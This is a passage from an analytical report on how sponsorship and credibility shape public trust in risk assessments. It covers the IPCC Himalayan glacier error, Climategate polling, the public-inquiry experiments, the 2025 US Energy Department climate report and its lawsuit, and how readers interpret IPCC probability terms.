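India's government objected to the glacier claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference. The final summary omitted the boxes containing the claim, but it remained in the main text and in a technical summary. It became famous anyway, so leaving a dramatic sentence out of the most widely read part of a report doesn't guarantee that people will overlook it.

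### Ten weeks from challenge to regret

The first prominent challenge to the IPCC's account of rapid glacier melting came from another commissioned report, a paper by the retired geologist V. K. Raina that India's environment ministry released in November 2009. The ministry had ordered the paper, according to Outlook India's *Frost Bites*. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, called it "voodoo science" and the ministry's support for it "extremely arrogant", according to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011). Oneindia (2010) reported that Murari Lal, a lead author of the IPCC chapter, "outright rejected" the idea that the chapter was wrong.

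Pachauri had some grounds for his contempt. Raina's paper suggested that the glaciers might be responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago, and Cogley and his co-authors rejected that along with the 2035 claim. They calculated that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999 to vanish by 2035. Kaser told MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) that the Himalayas would have to warm by 18°C, and stay that warm, for the highest glaciers to melt.

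The Sunday Times took up the story in mid-January. On 19 January Pachauri was still speaking hypothetically, saying "let's say we slipped up on one number" (AFP, 2010). A day later the IPCC (2010) issued a statement regretting the "poor application of well-established IPCC procedures". The statement began with a defence of the panel's broader conclusion about glaciers, and it did not mention the year 2035 or provide a correct version of the claim. In February Pachauri admitted that the mistake had "cost us dear", but he refused to apologise personally for one claim in a 3,000-page report.

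The original error was a failure of competence, but Pachauri also gave people a reason to doubt the panel's openness when he insulted a critic who was right about the date. Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam* (2010) reports that the Indian environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said he would not rely on "climate evangelists" like Pachauri and announced a national glacier institute and a domestic network to assess climate damage. Ramesh had lost confidence in the assessor, but he still accepted that the glaciers were receding.

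The glaciologists Kargel, Cogley and colleagues (2011) claimed much larger consequences in *Himalayan Glaciers*, writing that the error "helped to trigger a global political retreat" from climate negotiations. This is hard to accept without more evidence, because before the error became a scandal, the Copenhagen summit had failed to produce a binding treaty in December 2009 and the US climate bill had stalled in the Senate.

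### What the emails did to American opinion

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared two national surveys of American adults, one of 2,164 people in autumn 2008 and one of 1,001 around New Year 2010. Between the surveys, belief that global warming was happening fell 14 points, and trust in scientists as a source of information about it fell 9 points, to 74%. The second survey ended before the glacier scandal, so of the two events, only the email leak could have contributed to these declines.

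Only 29% of Americans said they had heard of the leaked emails, and 16% of those had not followed the story at all, so about a quarter of adults had followed it. Among those who had followed it, 47% said the story had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, while 11% said it had made them more certain that it was. In the same group, 53% said they trusted climate scientists less.

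These numbers limit how much of the fall in belief the emails could have caused. If only followers changed their minds, the share of them who would have had to stop believing in global warming is

0.14 / (0.29 × 0.84) ≈ 0.57.

That is more than the 47% who moved towards disbelief, and many of those were probably sceptics already. The emails could more easily account for the fall in trust, since 53% of followers is about 13% of all adults. Two other polls, taken two weeks apart in late 2009 with identical questions, also found an 11-point drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment. But people are unreliable judges of what changed their minds, and someone who never trusted climate scientists may still say a scandal lowered their trust.

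Among followers, 80% of conservatives but only 9% of liberals reported less trust. An individualistic worldview, which usually goes with opposition to government intervention, predicted the loss of trust even better than conservative ideology did. Leiserowitz and his co-authors attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence for what one wants to be true. The survey didn't record which politicians or broadcasters people had listened to, so it can't separate the effect of party cues from that of people's own values.

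### The recession, the weather and the news

Gallup found a clear decline in belief in global warming in the spring of 2009, before the emails were published. The recession is one possible cause. US unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10%, and people who worry more about their jobs tend to worry less about other dangers. This explains falling concern better than it explains why fewer people believed the planet was warming.

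Falling news coverage is another possible explanation for the decline in belief. By 2009 North American newspapers were printing about a third as many stories on global warming as at their 2007 peak, though the Copenhagen summit then briefly revived interest. Barack Obama's election may also have reassured some people. The share of Americans who thought the environment was improving rose from 26% to 41%, almost entirely among Democrats and independents. But Leiserowitz and his co-authors acknowledge that this optimism can't explain why fewer people believed the world was warming.

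Jon Krosnick, a Stanford opinion researcher, thought the weather was a more likely cause than the emails. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact*, he says scientists were "overreacting", because American opinion rarely changes much in two months. The weather record only weakly supports his explanation. The United States was slightly warmer than average in 2009, and its November was the third warmest on record. A cold, snowy December may have affected the New Year survey, but it could not have caused a decline that pollsters had found months earlier.

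### How long the effect lasted

Public attention faded within weeks. The ecologists William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google data to track searches for "climategate" in November and December 2009. Kelly (2014), in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*, reports that searches halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, which became news around the same time, faded at the same rate from a much higher peak. Searches for "global warming hoax" were more common in the year before the emails and the glacier scandal than in the year after.

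Google searches are poor evidence for Goldsmith's conclusion that there had been no long-term change in climate scepticism. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* points out that someone who looks up an alleged hoax may want either proof or a rebuttal. People who have already made up their minds may not search at all.

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky found that sceptical blogs' fascination with the emails kept growing after the public had lost interest, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014). The affair also undermined belief in global warming among American television weather presenters, and possibly their trust in climate scientists, according to Maibach (2011). More Americans trusted those presenters on global warming than trusted the mainstream news media, so the presenters' doubts may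 have reached viewers who had never heard of the emails. Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded in a later review, *The legacy of climategate* (2012), that the affair had had positive as well as negative effects.

### The inquiries

Several bodies investigated the scientists and cleared them of fraud. Pennsylvania State University exonerated Mann. In Britain the coal company Peabody Energy sent a House of Commons committee a memo accusing the East Anglia unit of "suppressing dissenting views", but the committee rejected the charge, as Common Dreams reports. An independent review of the unit concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were "not in doubt", as quoted by Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics. The review also warned that the emails were not always reliable evidence of what people had done.

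Scientists who are cleared of fraud may still have behaved badly. In *The legacy of climategate*, Grundmann (2012) compared social scientists' comments on the affair with what he considered problematic practices by climate scientists. He found general agreement that the field needed more openness.

The glacier error led to a larger inquiry into the IPCC. In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, commissioned the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, signed a $950,000 contract for the review. Although a suspicious reader could object that the IPCC had helped to choose its own examiner, the twelve committee members were volunteers, twelve outside experts reviewed their draft, and the result was not especially flattering.

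The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the IPCC's process "successful overall" but found that, in the case of the glaciers, the IPCC's authors had not carefully considered thoughtful review comments. The review editors, whose job was to make sure that they did, had not done so. The number of comments probably contributed, since reviewers had sent 90,000 on drafts of the whole assessment.

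The committee wanted the IPCC to enforce its existing rules on sources without peer review, such as the WWF report, and to label them clearly. It did not recommend banning them, because they sometimes contain information that journals lack. It also recommended that review editors pick out the most serious criticisms and require detailed answers to them. It called for an executive committee with members from outside climate science, and a plan for responding quickly to alleged errors. It warned that IPCC leaders could only hurt the panel's credibility by advocating particular policies.

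In October 2010 the council's co-chairs welcomed signs that the IPCC had begun to act on the review. The IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026) lists three sessions in 2011 and 2012 at which the panel appears to have amended its procedures. The panel now has a conflict of interest committee and was reviewing its procedures again in March 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

### Did trust return?

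By May 2011, when Leiserowitz and his co-authors had new survey figures, the main inquiries had reported.

| Answer | Autumn 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusts scientists on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Belief that global warming was happening had regained half of what it had lost. Trust in scientists had risen by 2 points, less than the 3-point margin of error of the 2010 survey alone. These figures are no evidence that the inquiries restored trust, although it might have fallen further without them.

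An experiment could test this by telling all participants about the emails and a random half about the inquiries' verdict. It would need many conservatives, because few liberals had lost trust and an exoneration could hardly have restored much among them.

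## Government sponsorship: public inquiries, funders and the 2025 US climate report

*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006), published three years before the East Anglia emails leaked, gives a possible reason why an inquiry that clears people may not restore trust in them. In its experiments, British readers trusted an official inquiry much more than a politician when the inquiry criticised the government, but hardly more when it cleared the government.

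A government that sponsors a report pays for it, often chooses the authors and may have an interest in what they conclude. Readers could object to any of these three things. Experiments can separate the objections, which are mixed in real cases such as the US Department of Energy's 2025 climate report.

### Borrowing a judge's reputation

A public inquiry is a temporary body, formally outside government, that a minister appoints to investigate a disaster or scandal and report in public. Unlike most commissioned risk reports, it examines something that has already gone wrong. But the arrangement is similar, because a minister sets the questions and somebody else writes the report.

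*What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) counts 24 British inquiries under way or planned in September 2025. Ministers often appoint a senior judge to lead an inquiry, because judges seem impartial and know how to handle complicated evidence. Critics still question an inquiry's independence when it reports to the department that ordered it, or when the minister can restrict access to evidence.

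Ministers may hope to benefit from the judge's reputation. In 1975 the political scientist Gavin Drewry argued that judges can make official decisions look legitimate in a way that politicians cannot, an idea that later writers called "borrowed authority". Ministers also take a risk, because the judge may criticise them. Sulitzeanu-Kenan quotes the Labour politician Roy Hattersley, who wrote that "politicians can abuse each other without serious people taking very much notice", but that a high court judge's criticism would be devastating. Drewry and Hattersley both assumed that the public believes judges more than politicians, which nobody had tested.

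### The same verdict from a judge and a politician

In July 2004 Sulitzeanu-Kenan recruited 474 UK citizens through an online survey company and showed them a news story about Nerpo, an invented drug with dangerous side effects. He modelled Nerpo on Opren, an arthritis drug that left the market in 1982 after 83 deaths. He added a statement in which the health minister had supported the drug's approval, to give readers some reason to blame the minister.

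The first experiment tested whether appointing an inquiry protects a minister from blame. Half the participants also read that the minister had asked "Lord Justice Fields", a senior appeal judge, to investigate all aspects of the affair. This had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the minister. Across both groups, the average responsibility score out of ten was 6.05 for the minister, 7.11 for the health department and 8.05 for the drug safety agency.

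In the second experiment, all participants read the story followed by a verdict. One version called the drug's approval reasonable, given what scientists knew at the time. The other called it a mistake and blamed the safety agency for doing nothing for nearly a year after an American warning. Some participants read that the verdict came from the judge's inquiry. Others read that the same words came from a speech in the House of Commons, given by the health minister if the verdict was favourable and by the leader of the opposition if it was critical.

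Participants then rated how biased the verdict was. Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed these ratings to measure credibility, so a higher score means the source seemed more neutral. The score doesn't measure whether the source seemed competent.

| Source | Verdict clears the department | Verdict criticises the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge-led inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

The judge scored 2.45 points higher than the politician when the verdict was critical, but only 0.28 points higher when it was favourable. Participants also rated the critical verdict as more accurate, giving it 6.92 out of ten compared with 5.43 for the favourable one. Sulitzeanu-Kenan concluded that people judge an inquiry partly by whether they can accept what it finds, a pattern he called conditional credibility.

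The judge's extra credibility did not produce any measurable extra influence. Participants who read the critical verdict held officials more responsible than those who read the favourable one (7.69 against 6.97), but the difference was about the same for the inquiry as for the speeches. The experiment was probably too small to settle this, however. The test statistic for the 0.72-point difference (F = 8.07) implies a standard error of

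0.72 / √8.07 ≈ 0.25 points.

Comparing the judge's influence with the politicians' doubles the standard error to 0.5 points, so the margin of error is about one point. The experiment could have missed the difference even if the judge was twice as influential as the politicians.

The finding about credibility is statistically much stronger, but it comes from one story in which most people already seemed to blame the department. The favourable verdict might have been more credible if the story had been about a blameless department. The sample was also unrepresentative, since 64% of participants were women, but weighting the answers to match the population's sex and voting intentions did not change which results were significant.

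Two features of the design also make the result harder to interpret. Participants saw surprisingly little difference between the verdicts, and their average ratings of how favourable each was to the department were less than one point apart on a ten-point scale. Also, no politician spoke against his own interest, and a minister who admitted a mistake might have gained as much credibility as the critical judge.

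Sulitzeanu-Kenan asked other researchers to repeat the experiment with different stories, but no direct replication appears to exist. Goodwin and colleagues reviewed 57 works on inquiries and found that most knowledge about inquiries comes from their own reports. Research on how ordinary readers react to those reports is scarce.

### The Hutton report

The best-known real parallel happened a few months before the experiments. In July 2003 the British government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a scientist who advised the Ministry of Defence. Hutton's hearings also covered claims that the government had put political pressure on the people who edited its 2002 dossier about Iraq's weapons.

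While Hutton was taking evidence, lawyers and politicians praised his inquiry as a model for others, and the Financial Times expected a "potentially damaging report". His report, published in January 2004, largely cleared the government. In a YouGov poll on 30 and 31 January, 55% of respondents called it a whitewash and 26% called it judicious and balanced. The chairman of a parliamentary committee later suggested to Hutton that he had been seen as a saint during the inquiry and as an "establishment lackey" as soon as he reported, and Hutton agreed.

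The report seems to have done little for the government that ordered it. Voting intentions barely moved, and Prime Minister Tony Blair's honesty ratings improved only slightly. Yet 54% of respondents in the YouGov poll wanted another judicial inquiry, this time into the Iraq war. Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that people often want an inquiry to confirm what they already believe, with more authority than they have. This could also explain why ministers keep appointing inquiries that don't reduce blame. The government's opponents agree to wait because they expect the judge to take their side, which gives the government time.

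Hutton's loss of public favour fits conditional credibility, but other explanations are possible. Newspapers criticised the report when it came out, and some respondents may have adopted their view. Others had followed the public hearings and may have concluded that the findings did not match the evidence. Critics also disputed Hutton's terms of reference (the instructions that define what an inquiry may examine) and his interpretation of them. The judge in the Nerpo experiment, by contrast, could investigate everything. Some people who called the real report a whitewash may have objected more to the scope of Hutton's inquiry than to his findings.

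### Who takes part in a study

A government has an obvious interest in the result of an inquiry into its own conduct. Testing whether government involvement is a problem in itself requires a subject on which the government has less at stake, such as food. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are harmful, and randomly varied who would carry it out. Each participant saw one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners, which were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation.

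A second experiment, with 627 people, described research into the health benefits of genetically modified grain and replaced the CDC with the Food and Drug Administration. In both experiments, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the partners would avoid bias, use the best evidence and listen to other views. The table shows how much each partner changed this fairness rating.

| Partner | Trans fats | Genetically modified grain |
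|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| Government agency | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Purdue University | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | +0.41 | +0.27 |

Kellogg's involvement clearly made the research seem less fair, and the campaigners' involvement made it seem fairer. The university's small positive effects could be due to chance, and the government agencies made practically no difference. In the first experiment, the CDC did make people slightly more willing to use the results, for example in choosing what to eat, but the Food and Drug Administration had no clear effect on this in the second.

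Respectable partners did not cancel out the company's effect. A study by all four organisations was rated 4.56 for fairness, compared with 4.91 for a study by the CDC alone. When Besley and colleagues asked another 222 people to explain their opinions, 77% of those who had read about a partnership with Kellogg's wrote something negative, compared with 28% of the rest. One respondent wrote that the company's interest in the outcome would make the results "completely invalid in my eyes".

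These findings only partly answer the question about government sponsorship. The agencies were partners in the research, not just funders, and Besley and colleagues chose organisations that students had viewed favourably in an earlier test. Participants signed up through an online marketplace for small paid tasks in 2015, before the COVID-19 pandemic made the CDC much more controversial. A less popular agency or a more political subject might have produced a different result.

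In *Values and Credibility in Science Communication*, Michaud and Turri (2018) varied whether a laboratory had government funding, private funding or both, and found that this affected how people judged its scientists. The Australian National University's *Big funding, big doubts* describes American research in which learning about scientists' financial motives lowered trust in science. Kimin Eom, one of the researchers, says that people's impressions of those motives depend partly on who funds the work and who presents it to the public.

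### Promises of independence

Sponsors often try to reassure readers by promising not to interfere. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* tested such promises with 1,263 people, using Kellogg's, Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists again. Some participants read that an agreement would keep the university's researchers at arm's length from the other partners. Others read that an independent board would oversee the project, or that the researchers would publish all their data and analyses.

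The arm's-length agreement raised perceived fairness by 0.42 points on the seven-point scale, and the board raised it by 0.28. Open data raised it by 0.17, but that difference could be due to chance. Replacing the campaigners with Kellogg's as the university's partner lowered fairness by 1.02 points, so the most effective promise, the arm's-length agreement, made up for about two fifths of the loss.

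In a second experiment with 1,076 people, two or three safeguards did no better than one. Partnerships between Purdue and Kellogg's scored between 4.45 and 5.20, depending on the safeguards, while those between Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, always scored at least 5.51.

The wording may have made the safeguards less effective, because just before reading about them, participants read that critics had complained about conflicts of interest in earlier research, which reminded them of the problem. The descriptions were also short, and a reader who could inspect a contract or meet the board might be more impressed.

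A disclaimer like the one on the Gladstone report doesn't address whether the sponsor could have influenced the authors. These experiments therefore don't show how well disclaimers work, though they give little reason to expect one on the first page to have much effect.

### Trust without persuasion

A sponsor that makes its report more credible may still not change what readers believe. In most studies of this question, researchers compare well-known sources, such as a national newspaper and a personal blog, which differ in many ways besides credibility. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) avoided this problem in *When Do Sources Persuade?* by inventing a news outlet, 24hr Nation, and randomly giving it a good or bad reputation.

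The experiment began with 2,497 Americans in October 2020. Some read that the news outlet 24hr Nation had won an award for independent journalism and, a week or so later, that it met every standard of a fictional media watchdog. Others read that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism and seriously violated the watchdog's standards. A control group saw only the name and logo. The bad reputation lowered trust in the outlet by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and roughly half of the effect on trust remained about six days later.

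Participants then read opinion articles that they believed came from the outlet. The first supported short-time work, a policy in which the state tops up employees' wages when a company cuts their hours. The article had no measurable effect on opinion at first, but support was 0.19 points higher on a five-point scale in the next round of interviews. The outlet's reputation made no detectable difference at either point.

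The outlet's reputation sometimes mattered on more partisan issues. An article in favour of trade protection moved readers 0.38 points towards its position when they had read good things about 24hr Nation, but 0.18 points away from it when they had read nothing about the outlet. A similar difference for an article on gun rights was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. A bad reputation also seemed to make the trade article more persuasive, which makes no sense if readers were responding to credibility. The researchers suggest that the good and bad descriptions may simply have made the outlet more familiar.

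A trusted source may still fail to persuade, because trust removes only one reason for rejecting an argument. Someone who believes an editorial is honest can still find it weak or disagree with its values. This probably matters less for risk reports than for opinion articles, because few readers can check a claim about glaciers or viruses themselves, so they have to rely more on the source. But a rise in trust doesn't prove that people have accepted the warning.

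### The 2025 US climate report

In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to review the science of climate change. They were the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick, all of whom had publicly disputed parts of the scientific consensus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), Wright picked them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the National Climate Assessment, the government's regular report on the subject.

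In July 2025, the Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, in which the five authors questioned how severe global warming would be. Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025) lists the effect of carbon dioxide on farming among the topics on which the authors took contrarian positions.

The report came out together with a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding. The agency had concluded then that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. The EPA cited the report 22 times in its proposal. It completed the repeal in February 2026 but relied mainly on a legal argument about the limits of its powers, so the report was more important to the proposal than to the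 final decision.

More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, wrote a rebuttal of over 400 pages. They said the five authors had used evidence selectively and misrepresented other people's research. The National Academies published a separate review in September 2025. Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger. The Academies had initiated and paid for the study themselves, so no government department set the committee's questions.

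A determined sceptic could still object to both replies. The 85 scientists were volunteers who came together to criticise a report, and the Academies decided to act when the EPA was already trying to repeal the finding. But the volunteers had a much wider range of expertise than five people could, and the Academies put their committee's draft through their usual outside review.

### What the lawsuit revealed

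The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the US government to be fairly balanced and to work openly. In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued, arguing that Wright's Climate Working Group had violated both requirements. Their complaint alleged that the department had hidden the group's existence for months and had chosen all its members for their scepticism. The group had met secretly at least 18 times, according to a digest in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

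Wright disbanded the group after the suit began, but the plaintiffs argued that the case should continue. On 17 September Judge William Young rejected the government's claim that the group was exempt because it had only exchanged "facts or information", as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reports. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the Energy Department had broken transparency law, and Young ordered the release of the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the Energy Department, Wright and the group had violated the act.

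Young ruled on how the government had assembled and run the group, not on whether its scientific claims were true, so a reader who takes "unlawful report" to mean "false report" has misread the ruling. The scientific case against the report comes from the rebuttal and the Academies.

The released emails show more about sponsorship than the ruling does. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes several, although the organisation was a plaintiff and naturally chose the most damaging ones. On 19 April 2025 a political official at the Energy Department told the five that their task was an update on "the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". Five days later an official wrote that the EPA had agreed to wait for their work and use it in the new regulation.

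The authors said in their preface that they had insisted on no editorial oversight from the government, and that the government had kept to this condition. The quoted emails don't contradict them. But an official can strongly influence a report without editing it, by choosing the authors, the question and the deadline. Wright chose both the question and the authors, whereas sponsors of National Academies studies can shape the question but cannot choose the committee.

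According to the email of 19 April, "the EPA team asked that the document be DOE-branded", meaning that it should carry the Energy Department's name. The agency that wanted to repeal the finding therefore asked for another department's name on the evidence. The email doesn't give a reason, but the EPA may have thought that a review from a separate department would look more independent than one of its own. If so, officials were choosing a sponsorship cue to influence how readers judged the review.

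No published poll seems to have measured whether the report changed Americans' beliefs about the climate or their trust in the department. Conditional credibility would predict a divided reaction. People who already thought that scientists exaggerated global warming could see Wright's choice of authors as correcting earlier bias, while people who accepted the consensus had a reason to dismiss the report before reading it. The secrecy might have widened the division, although probably far fewer people heard about the lawsuit than about the report's main claim.

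### The payer, the authors and the conclusion

The experiments measured different outcomes, but expressing each effect as a share of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Change | Outcome | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge-led inquiry criticises the government instead of clearing it | Credibility | +2.09 | 23% |
| A food company joins a study | Perceived fairness | −0.73 to −0.92 | 12–15% |
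| An agreement keeps researchers at arm's length from the other partners | Perceived fairness | +0.42 | 7% |
| A government agency joins a study | Perceived fairness | −0.02 to −0.03 | Under 1% |

On this evidence, readers object to a sponsor that wants a particular answer, not to government involvement as such, and they are most impressed when the report doesn't give the sponsor that answer. Kellogg's had an obvious interest in whether trans fats were harmful, while the CDC did not. The same government can be in either position. Federal money paid for both the National Climate Assessments and Wright's report, but in 2025 the administration was trying to repeal a regulation, and Wright's report might help it do so.

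The Nerpo result has two possible explanations, because the critical judge disappointed the sponsor and also told readers what most of them already thought. Suppose a reader believes there is a 30% chance that an inquiry is a sham, which would clear the department whatever the evidence showed. She expects an honest inquiry to reach the right verdict 90% of the time. If she has no opinion about the department's guilt, an honest inquiry is equally likely to clear or criticise it. After a favourable verdict, she should put the probability of a sham at

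0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 46%.

Her suspicion has risen by 16 points only because the verdict suits the sponsor. If she had been 80% sure that the department was guilty, an honest inquiry would clear it only 26% of the time, and by the same calculation her suspicion would rise to 62%. So both explanations can contribute, and neither requires the reader to be unreasonable. A critical verdict would prove to her that the inquiry was not a sham of this kind.

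None of these experiments varied who chose the authors, so it is harder to measure how much that choice matters. It was central to the lawsuit and affects how much a reader can learn from the conclusion. If Wright's five authors would have reached much the same view whatever the evidence, a reader learns very little about the climate from their reaching it. Even a committed sceptic would have had reason to pay attention if the same five had defended the endangerment finding. A sponsor that picks authors with known opinions therefore gives up most of the credibility it could have gained from a result it liked.

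Researchers could repeat the Nerpo experiment with a department that most people think behaved well, to find out how much of conditional credibility comes from the sponsor's interest and how much from readers' existing opinions. If readers still trusted a critical judge more than a favourable one, the sponsor's interest would be the better explanation. If they trusted the favourable judge more, that would suggest people trust inquiries that agree with them.

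## IPCC reports: probability words, deadlines and alarm

The US Energy Department had an obvious interest in what its 2025 climate report concluded, whereas the IPCC works for 195 governments whose interests conflict. Oil exporters, coal-burning countries and low-lying island states all send delegates, who must agree on every line of the summary that ministers and journalists read. The IPCC's authors write cautiously and use words such as "likely" with official numerical meanings, which most readers don't know. The best-known claim attributed to any IPCC report, that the world had "12 years" to prevent a climate catastrophe, is blunt and easy to understand, but the report doesn't make it.

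### How governments approve a summary

The panel has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. Each group writes a long report, a technical summary and a Summary for Policymakers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes three rounds of review, the first by experts, the second by experts and governments, and the third by governments alone. Delegates then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

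According to IPCC (2024), governments "accept" the chapters without debating each sentence, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced. After that, apart from minor edits, the authors may change the chapters only to make them consistent with the approved summary. The authors attend the approval session and can reject wording that their evidence does not support, which addresses the objection that a summary ought to follow the report.

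*The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the approval process, calls the summaries the IPCC's most circulated products and describes how their sentences end up in ministers' speeches and news coverage. Delegates therefore argue over the wording. In March 2023 they spent a week on the summary of the report synthesizing the whole assessment. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message.

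The same process may make the statements that pass it more credible. In the Nerpo experiment, readers trusted an inquiry more when it criticised the government that had appointed it. A warning about fossil fuels that Saudi Arabia has approved is similar, although few readers know who approved it.

Governments also disagree about when the reports should appear. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that at a meeting in late 2025, many wanted the next three working group reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine them first. They again failed to agree on a timetable.

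### What "very unlikely" means

The IPCC's scale has seven main terms for probability: "virtually certain" (above 99%), "very likely" (above 90%), "likely" (above 66%), "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%), "unlikely" (below 33%), "very unlikely" (below 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%).

In 2007 the IPCC used this scale for the Atlantic current whose collapse the Pentagon's consultants had imagined. The panel considered it "very unlikely" that the current would "undergo a large abrupt transition during the 21st century", which on this scale means a chance below 10%.

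Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how people interpret such sentences. They paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois $10 each to read 13 statements based on the 2007 report, including the one about the current, and estimate the probability the authors had in mind in each. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the official table of meanings at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

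The table combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another. Each figure is the median of the participants' estimates.

| Term | Official meaning | Estimate without numbers in the text | Estimate with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

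The median reader of "very unlikely" therefore put the probability at 33%, more than three times the official maximum. Readers who saw the numbers put it at 17%, which is still too high. These figures average three statements that used the term, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between statements with the same term, so the figures should apply reasonably well to the Atlantic current.

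Readers made the opposite mistake about dangers that scientists considered nearly certain. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. In both cases their estimates shifted towards the middle of the scale, so the IPCC's wording makes probable dangers seem less likely, and remote dangers more likely, than scientists consider them. Someone who read only the sentence about the current would probably worry more than its authors intended.

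The experiment may exaggerate the problem with "unlikely". Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the IPCC's statements to have enough with negative terms. One rewritten statement was that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A participant who missed the "not" would have given a very high number to a term that means below 10%.

The official table of meanings helped only a little. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought fitted each term. Only 13.5% of these ranges fell entirely within the official limits among participants who could consult the table, compared with 6.1% among those who couldn't. (Both figures exclude "more likely than not".) Putting numbers in the text helped more, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official limits, down from 53%.

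### The same words in 17 languages

The American results have largely been replicated elsewhere. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 usable responses. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. Putting numbers beside the words brought people's interpretations closer to the official meanings and made them more similar across languages.

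FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of people interpreted the language as the IPCC did, rising to 40% when they had the numbers. Translation can make matters worse. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the official meanings, and more varied, than those of British readers.

Where the numbers appear also matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested US intelligence agencies' probability scale with 924 people. Some saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, while others had to click or move the mouse to find it. Only the brackets helped substantially, raising agreement with the official meanings from 32% to 66%. On the intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, so officials who read both threat assessments and climate reports need two definitions of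 the phrase.

Budescu also wants the IPCC to change its official ranges to fit ordinary usage. About 40% of answers from Australian and British readers matched ranges based on what Americans said the terms meant, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. But part of this gain is automatic, because a wider range for "very likely" includes more answers. The wider range would also let IPCC authors use "very likely" for less certain conclusions, so the IPCC would need another term for the most certain ones.

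IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the international results. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quote Shreekant Gupta, who had coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, as saying that the panel would do well to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped to draft a summary, saw no reason for change, arguing that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that the officials understood, because someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three has no reason to object. Budescu and colleagues warn of this "illusion of communication".

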